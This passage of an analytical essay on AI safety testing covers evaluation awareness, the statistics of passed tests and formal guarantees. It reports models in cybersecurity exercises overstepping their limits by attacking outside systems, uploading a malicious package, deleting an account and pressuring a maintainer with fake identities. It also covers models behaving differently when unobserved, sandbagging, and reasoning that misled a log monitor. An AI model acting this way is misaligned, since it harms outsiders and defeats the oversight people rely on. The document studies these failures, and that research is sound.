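A tester now has to compare two batches of runs instead of two single runs. If the agent leaks in none of 100 test runs, it would have to leak in at least six of 100 matched runs from real use for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

An agent that behaves the same way in tests and in real use may still behave badly, for example by leaking every password in both. Consistent behavior does let the company apply test results to real use.

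It is hard to pair a test run with a matching run from real use, because any run that a tester sets up is a test. Many real sessions are private, and few closely match a test task. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, gathers 3,607 unverified reports of misbehaving agents from public posts, 121 of which a language model rated as severe. Even if all the reports are true, they don't show how often agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many sessions went well. They also have no matching test runs.

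### Noticing a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it may be in a test. A model can behave differently in testing and in deployment only if its input differs, so a sign of testing works like the hidden triggers that researchers have planted in models.

The Singapore laboratory Neo Research found that several Chinese models recognised safety tests and altered their responses (reported in Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). One of them, Kimi K2.6, scored 60% on evaluation awareness.

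OpenAI said in December 2026 that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Inconsistent data or unrealistic responses from simulated tools can give a test away. OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use, and uses auditing agents to look for misbehaviour. Monitoring internal use is the most relevant here because it covers work that nobody set up as a test. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found in UK AISI's pre-release tests that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

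A model's awareness that it is being tested may be hard to train away. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a small training run for which researchers had filtered out every example that mentioned being in an evaluation. As training went on, the model still said more often that it suspected it was in one.

A test-awareness score does not by itself show that a model behaves differently when it classifies a session as a test. A score from tests alone also does not show whether the model can distinguish tests from real use. A model that classifies 95% of tests as tests can distinguish them fairly well if it classifies only 2% of real sessions that way. If the rate is also 95% in real sessions, the model cannot distinguish the two, and its classifications give a tester no reason to expect better behavior in tests than in use.

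If a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested, a clean test record is much weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose a model passes 1,000 test runs but says in 95% of them that it suspects a test. Only the other 50 or so could show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. By the formula behind the rule of three, 50 clean runs put its failure rate in that condition below 5.8% with 95% confidence, whereas 1,000 such runs would put it below 0.3%. The model may also have suspected a test in some of the 50 without saying so.

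To find out whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour, researchers have to alter that awareness and keep the task the same. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, researchers found patterns of internal activity linked to test awareness in several openly available models, then strengthened or weakened those patterns and observed how the models behaved. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, which describes the same work, reports a significant effect on safety behaviour that differed from model to model.

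A model that notices it is being tested may behave better in order to pass, in which case the test overstates how safe the model is in real use. It may also comply more readily with a harmful request because nothing real seems to be at stake, and then the test overstates the danger. A company therefore can't tell which way to correct the results just from knowing that the model often notices tests.

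### Tests that reached the real internet

In the summer of 2026, several developers and evaluators found that their models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, described three incidents. A longer assessment from Anthropic in September added a fourth.

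All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in exercises where the model had to retrieve a secret from a target machine. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. No prompt specified which systems were in scope, and the usual cyber safeguards were off.

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
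- The unreleased research model lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule. It tested whether the internet it could reach was real, decided that it was a replica, and attacked neighbouring systems that belonged to outsiders.
- Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real, assumed that it was part of the exercise, downloaded user records and deleted an account.
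- The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into an outsider's machine after its attempts to give up had failed.

These runs refute the claim that Claude models never attack outsiders without permission. They also count against the pre-release audits Anthropic had relied on, which gave no warning of misconduct this severe. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and could not be solved within its scope.

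The incidents are compatible with a model behaving the same way in tests and in real use. A model that attacks whatever it can reach, both in a simulation and on the real internet, is behaving consistently, and in these incidents that consistency was part of the problem.

To see what would have changed the models' behavior, Anthropic replayed parts of the runs with altered evidence. One set of replays began where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the malicious upload. When researchers added signs that the system was real, the share of replays in which the model acknowledged this in its reasoning rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it kept acting outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. The model stopped uploading by the original route only when researchers added a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet. In 22% of those replays, it looked for a simulated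 place to upload the package instead.

Opus 4.7 responded to a different cue, which was whether it had permission. A registration record that made the company look more real barely changed how often the model touched its website (69% of replays without the record and 67% with it). A banner forbidding access cut the share to 23%, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero. A test that varied only how real the surroundings looked would have found almost no effect and missed the effect of permission.

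It remains unclear what the models believed. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had kept calling the internet a simulation, but it withdrew that explanation in September. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly labelled the evidence as real after only about 1 in 100 of its actions. When researchers showed the same outputs one at a time to fresh copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of them to be real. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, but found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. In a small matched comparison that changed only whether someone seemed to be watching, the model admitted possible harm in 27% of cases when told that no operator would read the answer, compared with 13% otherwise.

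The stated belief also misled a language model that Anthropic uses to review logs. This monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning, and about 50% when it saw only the actions and their results. A model's explanation can therefore lead a grader to miss a violation that is plainly in the log.

Because the logs are finished, a search could in principle establish exactly how many such incidents happened. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth incident because it left out a set of runs that also had internet access. A wider search covered 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million for review by Claude, and found no further case as severe. Confidence in that result depends on how well the search detects incidents.

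UK AISI discovered an incident of its own on July 28. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on a hacking task, with internet access deliberately switched on. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5 and one among the 35 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

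Mythos 5's rate of misconduct on the live internet was 21%, but the usual calculation of uncertainty would be wrong because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind. The rate also can't be compared directly with the 82% in Anthropic's simulation, because the tasks differed and Anthropic's auditor was trying to provoke misconduct. The institute says it can't yet tell how likely such conduct is elsewhere, or when the agents understood that their actions were real.

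Anthropic thinks this conduct is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. That is plausible, but hacking exercises cannot show how often the conduct occurs in ordinary use. The simulated replays with newer models leave a similar gap. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only in runs where they had correctly stated that their surroundings were simulated. This offers limited reassurance, because Mythos 5 also called its surroundings a simulation when it was on the real internet.

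The table sets out what testing can do with several of the claims about conduct.

| Claim | Logical form | What would refute it | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan: GPT-6.2 Astra cheats in 0.8% of runs | Rate | A clearly different rate in new runs of the same scenarios | A low average rate in those 25 scenarios |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra breaks restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparison of two rates | A higher rate for Astra in a larger set of the same tests | That ranking under OpenAI's test conditions |
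| Anthropic: its production models do not attack Hugging Face in the simulation | "Never", within one scenario | One run with the attack | An upper limit on the rate in that simulation |
| Anthropic: such misconduct is unlikely in ordinary use | Rate in real use | Frequent cases in logs of ordinary use | Very little, unless the test tasks resemble ordinary use |
| Anthropic: the 481 million transcripts contain no further incident as severe | "None", in a finite set | One overlooked transcript | The whole claim, if the search recognises every incident |
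| The agent stops when told | Duty with an immediate deadline | One further action after the order | A low failure rate for the orders and moments tested |
| The agent reports every incident | Duty without a deadline | No finite log, unless the company adds a deadline | Reporting of the incidents that testers knew about |
| The model behaves the same in tests and in use | Hyperproperty | Matched batches of runs with clearly different conduct | No large difference for the cues that testers varied |

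## What developers conclude from passed tests

The company cannot prove that its office agent is safe, but it still has to decide whether to install it, and the developer of the underlying model had to decide whether to release it. Much of a developer's evidence about dangerous capabilities comes from tests in which the model failed to do something harmful. A developer can treat enough of these failures as grounds for releasing the model without special safeguards, or it can keep safeguards in place until the evidence is strong enough to remove them.

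### How much a pass changes the odds

Suppose a developer asks a new model to break into a practice network, and the model fails. The developer counts this as a *pass*, because the model showed no sign of the dangerous capability. The model may really lack the capability, or the test may have missed it. Bayes' theorem weighs the two possibilities:

P(capable | pass) / P(incapable | pass) = [P(capable) / P(incapable)] × [P(pass | capable) / P(pass | incapable)]

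Suppose the developer initially put the probability that the model was capable at 20%, or odds of 0.25. A capable model would pass this test 30% of the time, perhaps because the set-up doesn't bring out its full ability. An incapable model would pass 95% of the time, because graders occasionally record a success that didn't happen. After a pass, the odds that the model is capable are 0.25 × 0.30 / 0.95, or about 0.079, which is a probability of about 7%.

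The pass is evidence of safety, because it cuts the probability that the model can break into networks from one in five to about one in fourteen. But a developer who announces after every such pass that the model cannot break into networks will be wrong about one time in fourteen.

The 30% miss rate matters most and is the hardest number to measure. The developer would have to test a collection of models that have the capability and count how many the test misses. If capable models always passed, for example because they failed on purpose, the probability that a model has the capability would be 20.8% after a pass, slightly higher than before the test.

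More tests help a great deal if they are independent, meaning that a capable model's chance of passing one does not depend on whether it passed the others. The middle column of the table assumes independence. The last column assumes instead that one capable model in ten hides its ability in every test, while the other nine behave as in the middle column.

| Tests passed | Probability that the model is capable, with independent tests | The same, if one capable model in ten always hides its ability |
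|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3% | 8.9% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| 11 | 0.00008% | 4.2% |

If the tests are independent, eleven passes bring the probability below one in a million, about 10,000 times lower than three passes do. A 10% chance of a single shared cause removes nearly all of that gain. The probability in the last column is higher after eleven passes than after three, because an incapable model has a 43% chance of at least one false alarm in eleven tests, while a model that hides its ability never triggers one.

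Hiding is only one reason that eleven tests might all miss the same capability. They might also use the same inadequate tools or be versions of a single task. A developer who counts tests without checking how much they overlap can therefore be wrong by a factor of thousands.

### Google DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerned *scheming*, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. They argued that the model lacked the abilities it would need to cause severe harm by scheming, even if it had bad goals. They did not try to show that its goals were good.

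The argument has two main premises:

- To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both *stealth* at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic *situational awareness*. Stealth is the ability to get around oversight, and situational awareness is the ability to work out and use facts about its own deployment.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. The second premise is easier to defend than claiming that the model lacks both abilities, because weak results on either set of tests would be enough to support it. The first premise depends on a comparison with human employees. Phuong and colleagues reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to do the same.

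The evidence for the second premise came from five stealth tests and eleven tests of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model works in customer support and can resolve more tickets by breaking the company's rules if an overseer doesn't catch it. In one test of situational awareness, it has to write an angry email and must first work out that it needs to switch off a swear-word filter.

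Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), gives the results of 50 attempts at each test. The model failed every attempt at eight of the eleven situational-awareness tests. Its highest success rate on the other three was 42%, on a test that required it to change its own settings to gain access to more tools. It had low success rates on three of the five stealth tests, but succeeded about 44% of the time on Decision Sabotage and about 35% on Oversight Pattern, which the report describes as similar to human performance.

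Google concluded that the model had not reached its critical level for this risk. The tests used a preview version from March 2025, while the overall conclusion about critical levels covered versions up to June. The model also succeeded at some of the tests, so the table above, which assumes it succeeded at none, doesn't give the probability that it could scheme.

### An external review of the argument

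Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. For each result, they asked how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false, which is the comparison in the formula. They published verdicts in words instead of numbers because the probabilities were highly subjective and the tests overlapped.

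The reviewers found moderate support for the claims that the model did not robustly show top human-level stealth on these tasks and did not reliably show the kinds of situational awareness the tests measured. They found only weak support for the broader claims that it lacked the stealth and the situational awareness that would matter in deployment. The safety case needs at least one of these broader claims.

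The eleven situational-awareness tests counted for much less because they were so alike. In nine of them, the model had to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file. The other two involved repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. In the invented example, the same correction raises the probability from less than one in a million to 0.8%.

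Most of the tests also covered only a single session, so they could miss what an agent learns about its situation by keeping notes between sessions. A model could fail for unrelated reasons too, such as poor tool use or a lack of persistence, so some failures are weak evidence that it lacks awareness.

The reviewers gave the most weight to two stealth tests, one in which the model had to cover its tracks and one in which it had to get forbidden content past a classifier. They thought poor results in the customer-support test could come as easily from bad planning as from a lack of stealth. They counted Oversight Pattern and Decision Sabotage as weak evidence against the safety case. In Decision Sabotage, models swayed people's decisions undetected in 35% to 56% of cases, although this may measure persuasion more than stealth.

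The review also disputes the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. Neither error required skilled concealment to cause harm, because the normal checks failed.

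CrowdStrike is the stronger example because Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' definition of severe harm, which starts at $1 billion of damage or about 100 deaths. Both incidents show that a harmful change can pass ordinary oversight when it looks like routine work, but they were accidents, so they don't show that a schemer would succeed. A model with access to such a system might only need to write a plausible-looking update to cause harm.

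DeepMind had already acknowledged many of the problems. By the reviewers' account, Phuong and colleagues warned that the tests might be too hard or too specific, that the human comparison scores were few and noisy, and that a model might sandbag or recognise a test. They also noted that a model could act faster than its overseers and that companies might have financial reasons to watch AI agents less closely than employees. They expected the argument to hold for the model's immediate successors, within about four months. The reviewers objected that DeepMind had neither estimated these remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

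DeepMind clarified the main claim before the review began and had the chance to comment on a draft. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the argument to decide on deployment or had published it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard of a deployment decision. Some of their criticisms, such as that the argument does not analyse operational hazards, would be unfair to a research paper. The overlap between the tests is a problem in either case. One of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, had already joined John Rushby in criticising black-box testing, so the review's scepticism about such tests is not independent of that earlier criticism.

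In November 2025, before the review appeared, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* had described this approach to misalignment as exploratory. Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven situational-awareness challenges and one of the four stealth challenges. DeepMind wrote that it did not tie these results to explicit criteria for accepting risk. The results are therefore more like an extra check than a safety case, which better suits the strength of the evidence.

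### Acting when a danger cannot be ruled out

A developer can also take precautions because its tests have not given it enough confidence that a model lacks dangerous capabilities. Anthropic did this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Under its policy at the time, a model needed stronger protections if it reached a set capability threshold, or if the company had not determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" that threshold.

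The threshold concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had determined that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the stronger protections. It had not determined whether Opus 4 needed them, and it released the model with them switched on. They included classifiers that block a narrow range of dangerous answers, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic later said that, because the model had performed better on tests, it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop such weapons.

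After this decision, Anthropic still had to show that the model was incapable of something, because it also ruled out the need for the next, stronger level of protection. That judgement was the usual kind of inability claim, so a developer that acts on doubt at one threshold still faces the same problem at the threshold above it.

Anthropic's 2026 biology judgements follow the same pattern. Its policy then had a lower threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and a higher threshold for help with novel ones. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one.

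Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. If the judgement about novel weapons is wrong, an attacker would still have to get past Fable's safeguards or the vetting for Mythos.

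The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, but doubted that tests of this kind would catch a step change in advance. Correct "not crossed" verdicts on earlier models give little assurance about the first model that does cross, if its ability arrives suddenly.

The news site gentic.news makes a related complaint about an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic applied protections for both biology thresholds, although it had concluded that the model met only the lower one. The site argues that defining a threshold by the final dangerous ability biases the verdict towards "not crossed", because tests rarely demonstrate the whole ability. It suggests adding intermediate warning levels.

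In two other cases, later evidence resolved the doubt in opposite directions. Google DeepMind at first could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached its critical level for weapons of mass destruction, but concluded after further analysis that it had not. With GPT-6 Astra, the Zero Energy results later confirmed OpenAI's concern about the model's cyber risk. A rule that waited for proof of danger would have worked for the first model and failed for the second, and nobody knew in advance how either case would turn out.

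Taken literally, "cannot rule out" would apply to almost every model, so in practice the developer must mean that the probability is still too high. How high is too high depends on what the precautions cost and how much harm they would prevent. If p is the probability that the model is capable, H the harm that safeguards would then prevent and c their cost, the safeguards are worth having when

p × H > c

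At the 7% probability from the single test above, precautions are worth having if the harm they would prevent is more than about 14 times their cost. At 0.8%, the harm has to be more than about 130 times their cost. For a weapon that could kill thousands of people, even the smaller probability justifies considerable expense. Under this formula, two careful developers can agree on every test result and still decide differently, because they may disagree about the size of the harm, or one may ignore the harm to people who never use the model.

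### Warning thresholds and the time between tests

Developers don't test every version of a model fully, and capabilities keep improving between tests. Google DeepMind therefore sets *alert thresholds* below its *critical capability levels*, the levels at which it thinks a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. If a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next test will reach the critical level.

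For this assumption to hold, the gap has to cover all the progress in between. Let C be the critical level, G the factor by which capability can grow before the next test, and u the factor by which the tests understate what the model can do. The alert threshold A then has to satisfy

A ≤ C / (G × u)

Suppose a model becomes critical when it can complete hacking tasks that take an expert 40 hours, and the developer tests every four months. The AI Security Institute estimates that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, so it grows by a factor of 1.8 between tests. The alert threshold should therefore be no higher than about 22 hours, or 11 hours if the developer's set-up brings out only half of the model's real ability.

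If progress speeds up and the length doubles every two months, the successor to a model that tested just below 22 hours could reach nearly 89 hours by the next test. The buffer would then have failed even though every test result was accurate. Sudden jumps are worse. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra solved it in all its completed runs, so a threshold based on success on that network would have given no warning between the two.

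Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows the company to test more often or adjust its thresholds if the pace of progress suggests that the buffer is too small. But the company first has to notice the change in pace, and its main source of information is the same series of tests.

UK AISI suggests testing again when a model beats the previous best during training, when the developer adds tools or allows fine-tuning, and when outside research gives users new ways to bring out a model's abilities.

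Google's cybersecurity tests show a warning threshold working as intended. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold, and Google responded with more frequent testing and faster work on safeguards. Gemini 3 Pro later solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, up from 6 for the earlier models. By then, Google DeepMind had commissioned 13 harder challenges that simulated complete attacks. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of these from start to finish, and the company concluded that the model was still below the critical level.

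The system's successes triggered the alert, but the developer based its conclusion on the system's failures in a new set of tests. An alert gives the developer a reason to look more closely and time to prepare, but it does not make it any easier to establish afterward that the system cannot do something.

Thresholds also depend on what the developer thinks a test measures. On a benchmark of machine-learning research tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro's best runs scored between 50% and 125% of the best human-written solutions. This did not trigger an alert because Google had set the threshold above human performance. The tasks were short and self-contained, so the company expected AI systems to match people on them long before they could do a researcher's whole job. This is reasonable, but the threshold then rests on a judgement about how the benchmark relates to real research, which the benchmark results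 cannot confirm.

Google had no dedicated test for a related critical level, which concerned speeding up AI development as a whole. *Gemini 2.5* gives the verdict "likely no" because the model had stayed below the alert threshold for a different level. A developer can make such an inference, but it should carry less weight than a direct test, and the word "likely" at least signals this.

### What company frameworks and the EU code ask tests to show

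Google's current framework, from April 2026, adds *tracked capability levels* for significant risks that arise before a critical level. One of them covers stealth and situational awareness, the abilities central to the 2025 safety case. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the changes, describes these levels as a trigger for proportionate assessment and safeguards. They partly answer the objection that thresholds are set only at the most dangerous capabilities, because a model can show partial ability in a test long before it reaches those capabilities.

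Under the framework, Google's testers should use the tools and computing power that people are likely to combine with the model. The framework also calls for conservative tests, because outsiders may try harder than Google's own testers to bring out a dangerous ability. The exception is AI research, where Google doesn't expect anyone to put in significantly more effort than it does. To assess that risk, Google may also look at how much its models have sped up its own work.

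If the assessment finds that a model has reached neither a tracked nor a critical level, Google DeepMind deems the risk acceptable for further development and deployment. If the model has reached a critical level, the company needs a safety case to show that its safeguards are good enough. A model that has reached neither level therefore needs only a passed assessment, not a separate argument that it is safe to deploy.

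Google can accept the risk from a model at the tracked level for misalignment if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the inclinations that would lead to significant harm. To make this judgement from tests of behaviour, Google must infer how the model is disposed to act in general, including in situations the testers did not create. Google acknowledges in its framework that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

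The European Union's main guidance is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most advanced models, which the Act classifies as having systemic risk. Signatories promise state-of-the-art evaluations that minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model, such as sandbagging. Under the weighing rule, this is a promise to reduce the chance that a capable model passes.

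The code also asks signatories to define measurable risk tiers and to leave a safety margin. The margin should allow for improvements after the assessment (G in the formula above) and for tests that understate what the model can do (u). The code doesn't set a size for the margin or a probability at which a risk becomes acceptable. It requires developers to justify their own choices, so two developers could follow it with very different margins.

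Google's framework and the EU code call for a reasoned judgement about whether a dangerous capability is present, rather than proof that it is absent. Such a judgement is the most that testing can support. But it usually ends in a yes-or-no decision about deployment, and developers can easily overlook the uncertainty behind it.

### Alarms and certificates

Many evaluators would say that dangerous-capability tests are meant to serve as alarms, so criticizing them for what a pass fails to prove misses their purpose. Google calls its own tests "early warning evaluations" and says they aim to identify models that reach a critical level. A model has to succeed only once to set off the alarm, and an alarm that catches some dangers is worth having even if it misses others. Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, warns against trusting evaluations but also against ignoring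 them, since people who dismissed them have repeatedly been wrong about what AI systems could do.

Past results from these tests support this view. They prompted Google to speed up its cyber safeguards and Anthropic to add safeguards to Opus 4 before it was sure they were needed. A developer that accepted only certificates would have had no reason to act in either case.

But developers also take reassurance when tests for dangerous capabilities find nothing alarming. According to Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro, for example, outside testers found that the model had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". The company agreed that this could affect users, but thought severe harm very unlikely because the model was not capable enough of stealth and situational awareness. It thus used the model's failures on one set of tests to discount misconduct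 that other testers had observed. The company may well have been right, but its argument holds only if those failures show a real inability in deployment. Barrett and colleagues had found only weak support for that kind of claim about the earlier model.

Commercial and political uses of test results reinforce this tendency. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, observe that evaluations serve as marketing, tools of governance and evidence for or against regulation. The companies that build and sell the models also play a large part in designing the tests. A customer who reads that a model "did not reach" a critical level is unlikely to ask how often a capable model would have got the same result.

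How reliable a test has to be depends on what the developer does with the result, even if the developer calls the test an alarm. If the developer would add the same safeguards whatever the result, missing a danger does little harm. If a clean result means release without those safeguards, the developer is using the test to certify safety and should be able to say how likely a dangerously capable model was to pass. Apollo Research (2026) points out that evaluation awareness makes this likelihood harder to estimate.

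The Torchbearer Community newsletter reports co-founder Gabriel Alfour's argument that even perfectly reliable warnings matter only if somebody has to act on them. According to Alfour, no meaningful regulation yet stops or restricts a model because of its test results. Google's framework largely lets Google decide how to respond to an alert. Its response may include moving the alert threshold if the company judges that the risk is still acceptable and the critical level still distant.

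## What would justify a stronger guarantee

Passed tests support a claim about untested cases only when the tester also knows something else about the system. The developers in the previous section mostly relied on judgement for that knowledge. Engineers and mathematicians have found firmer sources: a limit on the system's size, added noise that makes the system respond similarly to similar inputs, mathematical proof, monitors that block forbidden actions, and evidence from inside the system. Each can give a stronger guarantee than tests alone, but only for some systems and some claims.

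### A limit on the size of the system

A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare describes a box with two buttons and a light. One button turns the light on and the other turns it off. After an hour of experiments, a student would draw a diagram with two states, on and off. A different box could behave identically until someone pressed the "on" button four times in a row. Unless the student knows an upper limit on the number of states, no finite number of presses can rule out every box of this kind.

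Both boxes are *finite-state machines*, in which the current state and the next input determine the output and the next state. Edward Moore began the study of such machines as black boxes in a 1956 paper of thought experiments. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Automata, experiments with* states that no algorithm can work out the structure of every such machine from outside if the number of states is unknown, though this is possible for a great many of them.

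With a limit on the number of states, a finite set of tests can be complete. Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, showed how to build one. Suppose the design has n states and the tester assumes that the machine under test has at most m. Each test then has three parts:

1. Inputs that bring the machine to some state and usually take one step from it, so that the tests cover every step in the design.
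2. Any sequence of up to m − n further inputs, to reach states that the design does not have.
3. Inputs that reveal which state the machine is in.

If the machine passes all these tests and has at most m states, it matches the design on every input sequence of any length.

For example, a locked turnstile does nothing when pushed. A coin unlocks it, and further coins change nothing. Pushing the unlocked turnstile lets one person through and locks it again. The design has two states, and a push reveals which one the turnstile is in. If the real turnstile also has at most two states, three tests are enough to check that it matches the design: pushing twice, inserting two coins and then pushing, and inserting one coin and then pushing twice.

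Suppose a faulty turnstile locks again at the fourth coin in a row. It needs four states to track zero, one, two or three coins, and it passes all three tests. Each extra state the tester allows for doubles the number of tests, because there are two possible inputs to insert.

| Extra states allowed | Tests needed | Do they catch the four-coin fault? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | No |
| 1 | 6 | No |
| 2 | 12 | Yes |
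| 10 | 3,072 | Yes |
| 30 | 3.2 billion | Yes |
| 62 | 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> | Yes |

The last row could occur in practice. Vaandrager, Fiterău-Broștean and Melse point out in *Completeness of FSM Test Suites Reconsidered* (2024) that each additional yes-or-no variable in a program can double its number of states. A single five-bit counter in the turnstile's software could give it 64 states, 62 more than the design has.

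In the worst case, no choice of tests avoids this growth. *Black Box Checking* (Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis) proves this with a machine that works like a combination lock, an example from Moore. A machine that jams only after one particular six-digit code needs just seven states. A tester who has pressed fewer than a million keys has missed at least one code, and a machine that jams on that code would have produced the same record as one that never jams. The argument about agents A and B therefore applies even to a machine this small.

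Most machines are easier to test than combination locks. Peled and colleagues show that for almost all randomly generated machines, a fairly short test finds an error if there is one. But the number of tests needed to be certain that there is no error still grows exponentially with the number of extra states.

A size limit even makes some liveness properties testable. Suppose a deterministic program has at most ten states, and a tester repeats the same three inputs 11 times while a fault is open, without the program ever reporting it. At least two of the rounds must have started in the same state, so if the inputs keep repeating, the program will repeat the stretch between those two points forever and never report the fault. The tester has therefore refuted "eventually reports the fault" with a finite log, which would be impossible without the limit.

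The strength of the guarantee depends on how the tester arrived at the limit on the number of states. Chow admitted that the tester has to estimate it by judgement, and in his three trials he assumed that the correct version had as many states as the design. The method still found eight errors in a graphics program with seven states and 18 inputs, using about 400 short tests. But Vaandrager and colleagues observe that Chow justified his estimate by the effort people had put into analysing the design, which a black-box tester cannot do. Without such support for the estimate, a pass shows only that the machine is either correct or has more states than the tester assumed.

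Vaandrager and colleagues propose the more realistic assumption that a few inputs are enough to get from some common scenario to any faulty state. For the turnstile, the common scenarios are "just switched on" and "one coin inserted". The same 12 tests then cover every machine in which each state can be reached from one of these scenarios with at most two inputs. Such a machine can have up to 11 states instead of four. They found preliminary support for the assumption in software for several network protocols.

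None of this applies to a language model. A model that samples its words is not deterministic. The tester must also be able to reset the system, and a new conversation does not reset an agent that has already changed files or sent emails. Peleska (2008) notes that hardware limits every system to a finite number of states, but that this limit is far too large for tests of this kind. Chow's method suits small components around the model, such as a program that tracks whether the manager has approved an action.

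### Noise that makes neighbouring inputs behave alike

An attacker can make an image classifier mislabel a photograph it had labelled correctly by altering the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Many defences passed their designers' tests, but stronger attacks later broke them. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) presents a defence with a guarantee that covers every small change, including those nobody has tried.

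The method, *randomized smoothing*, wraps any classifier in a vote. It makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common label. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With two possible labels, if the classifier gives a noisy copy the winning label with probability p, the vote cannot change for any alteration smaller than

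R = σΦ<sup>−1</sup>(p)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a share p of the distribution lies below the point Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p) standard deviations above the mean. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. With more than two labels, the formula is still valid if p is above one half, though it can understate the radius.

The proof asks how bad the classifier could be, given only p. Suppose that an attacker shifts the image by δ. The noisy copies of the shifted image overlap heavily with those of the original. In the worst case, all the copies with a different label lie on the side towards which the attacker is moving, beyond a flat boundary. The winning label then has probability

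Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

after the shift. This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than R. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius is possible if p is all that anyone knows about the classifier.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and all 1,000 noisy copies of a photograph get the label "dog". The formula behind the rule of three gives 95% confidence that p is at least 99.7%, which gives a radius of 1.37. With 100,000 copies, all labelled "dog", the radius would be 2.01. An alteration of size 1 could change one pixel by the full range of brightness, or each of 1,000 pixels by about 3% of that range.

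So a finite sample supports a claim about infinitely many images, with a stated confidence. The argument about A and B does not refute this claim, because the guarantee covers the vote and not the classifier inside it. The classifier may have a trigger image beside the photograph, but the chance of noise producing exactly that image is negligible, so it cannot change the vote. A group of trigger images large enough to win the vote nearby would also have appeared among the noisy copies of the original.

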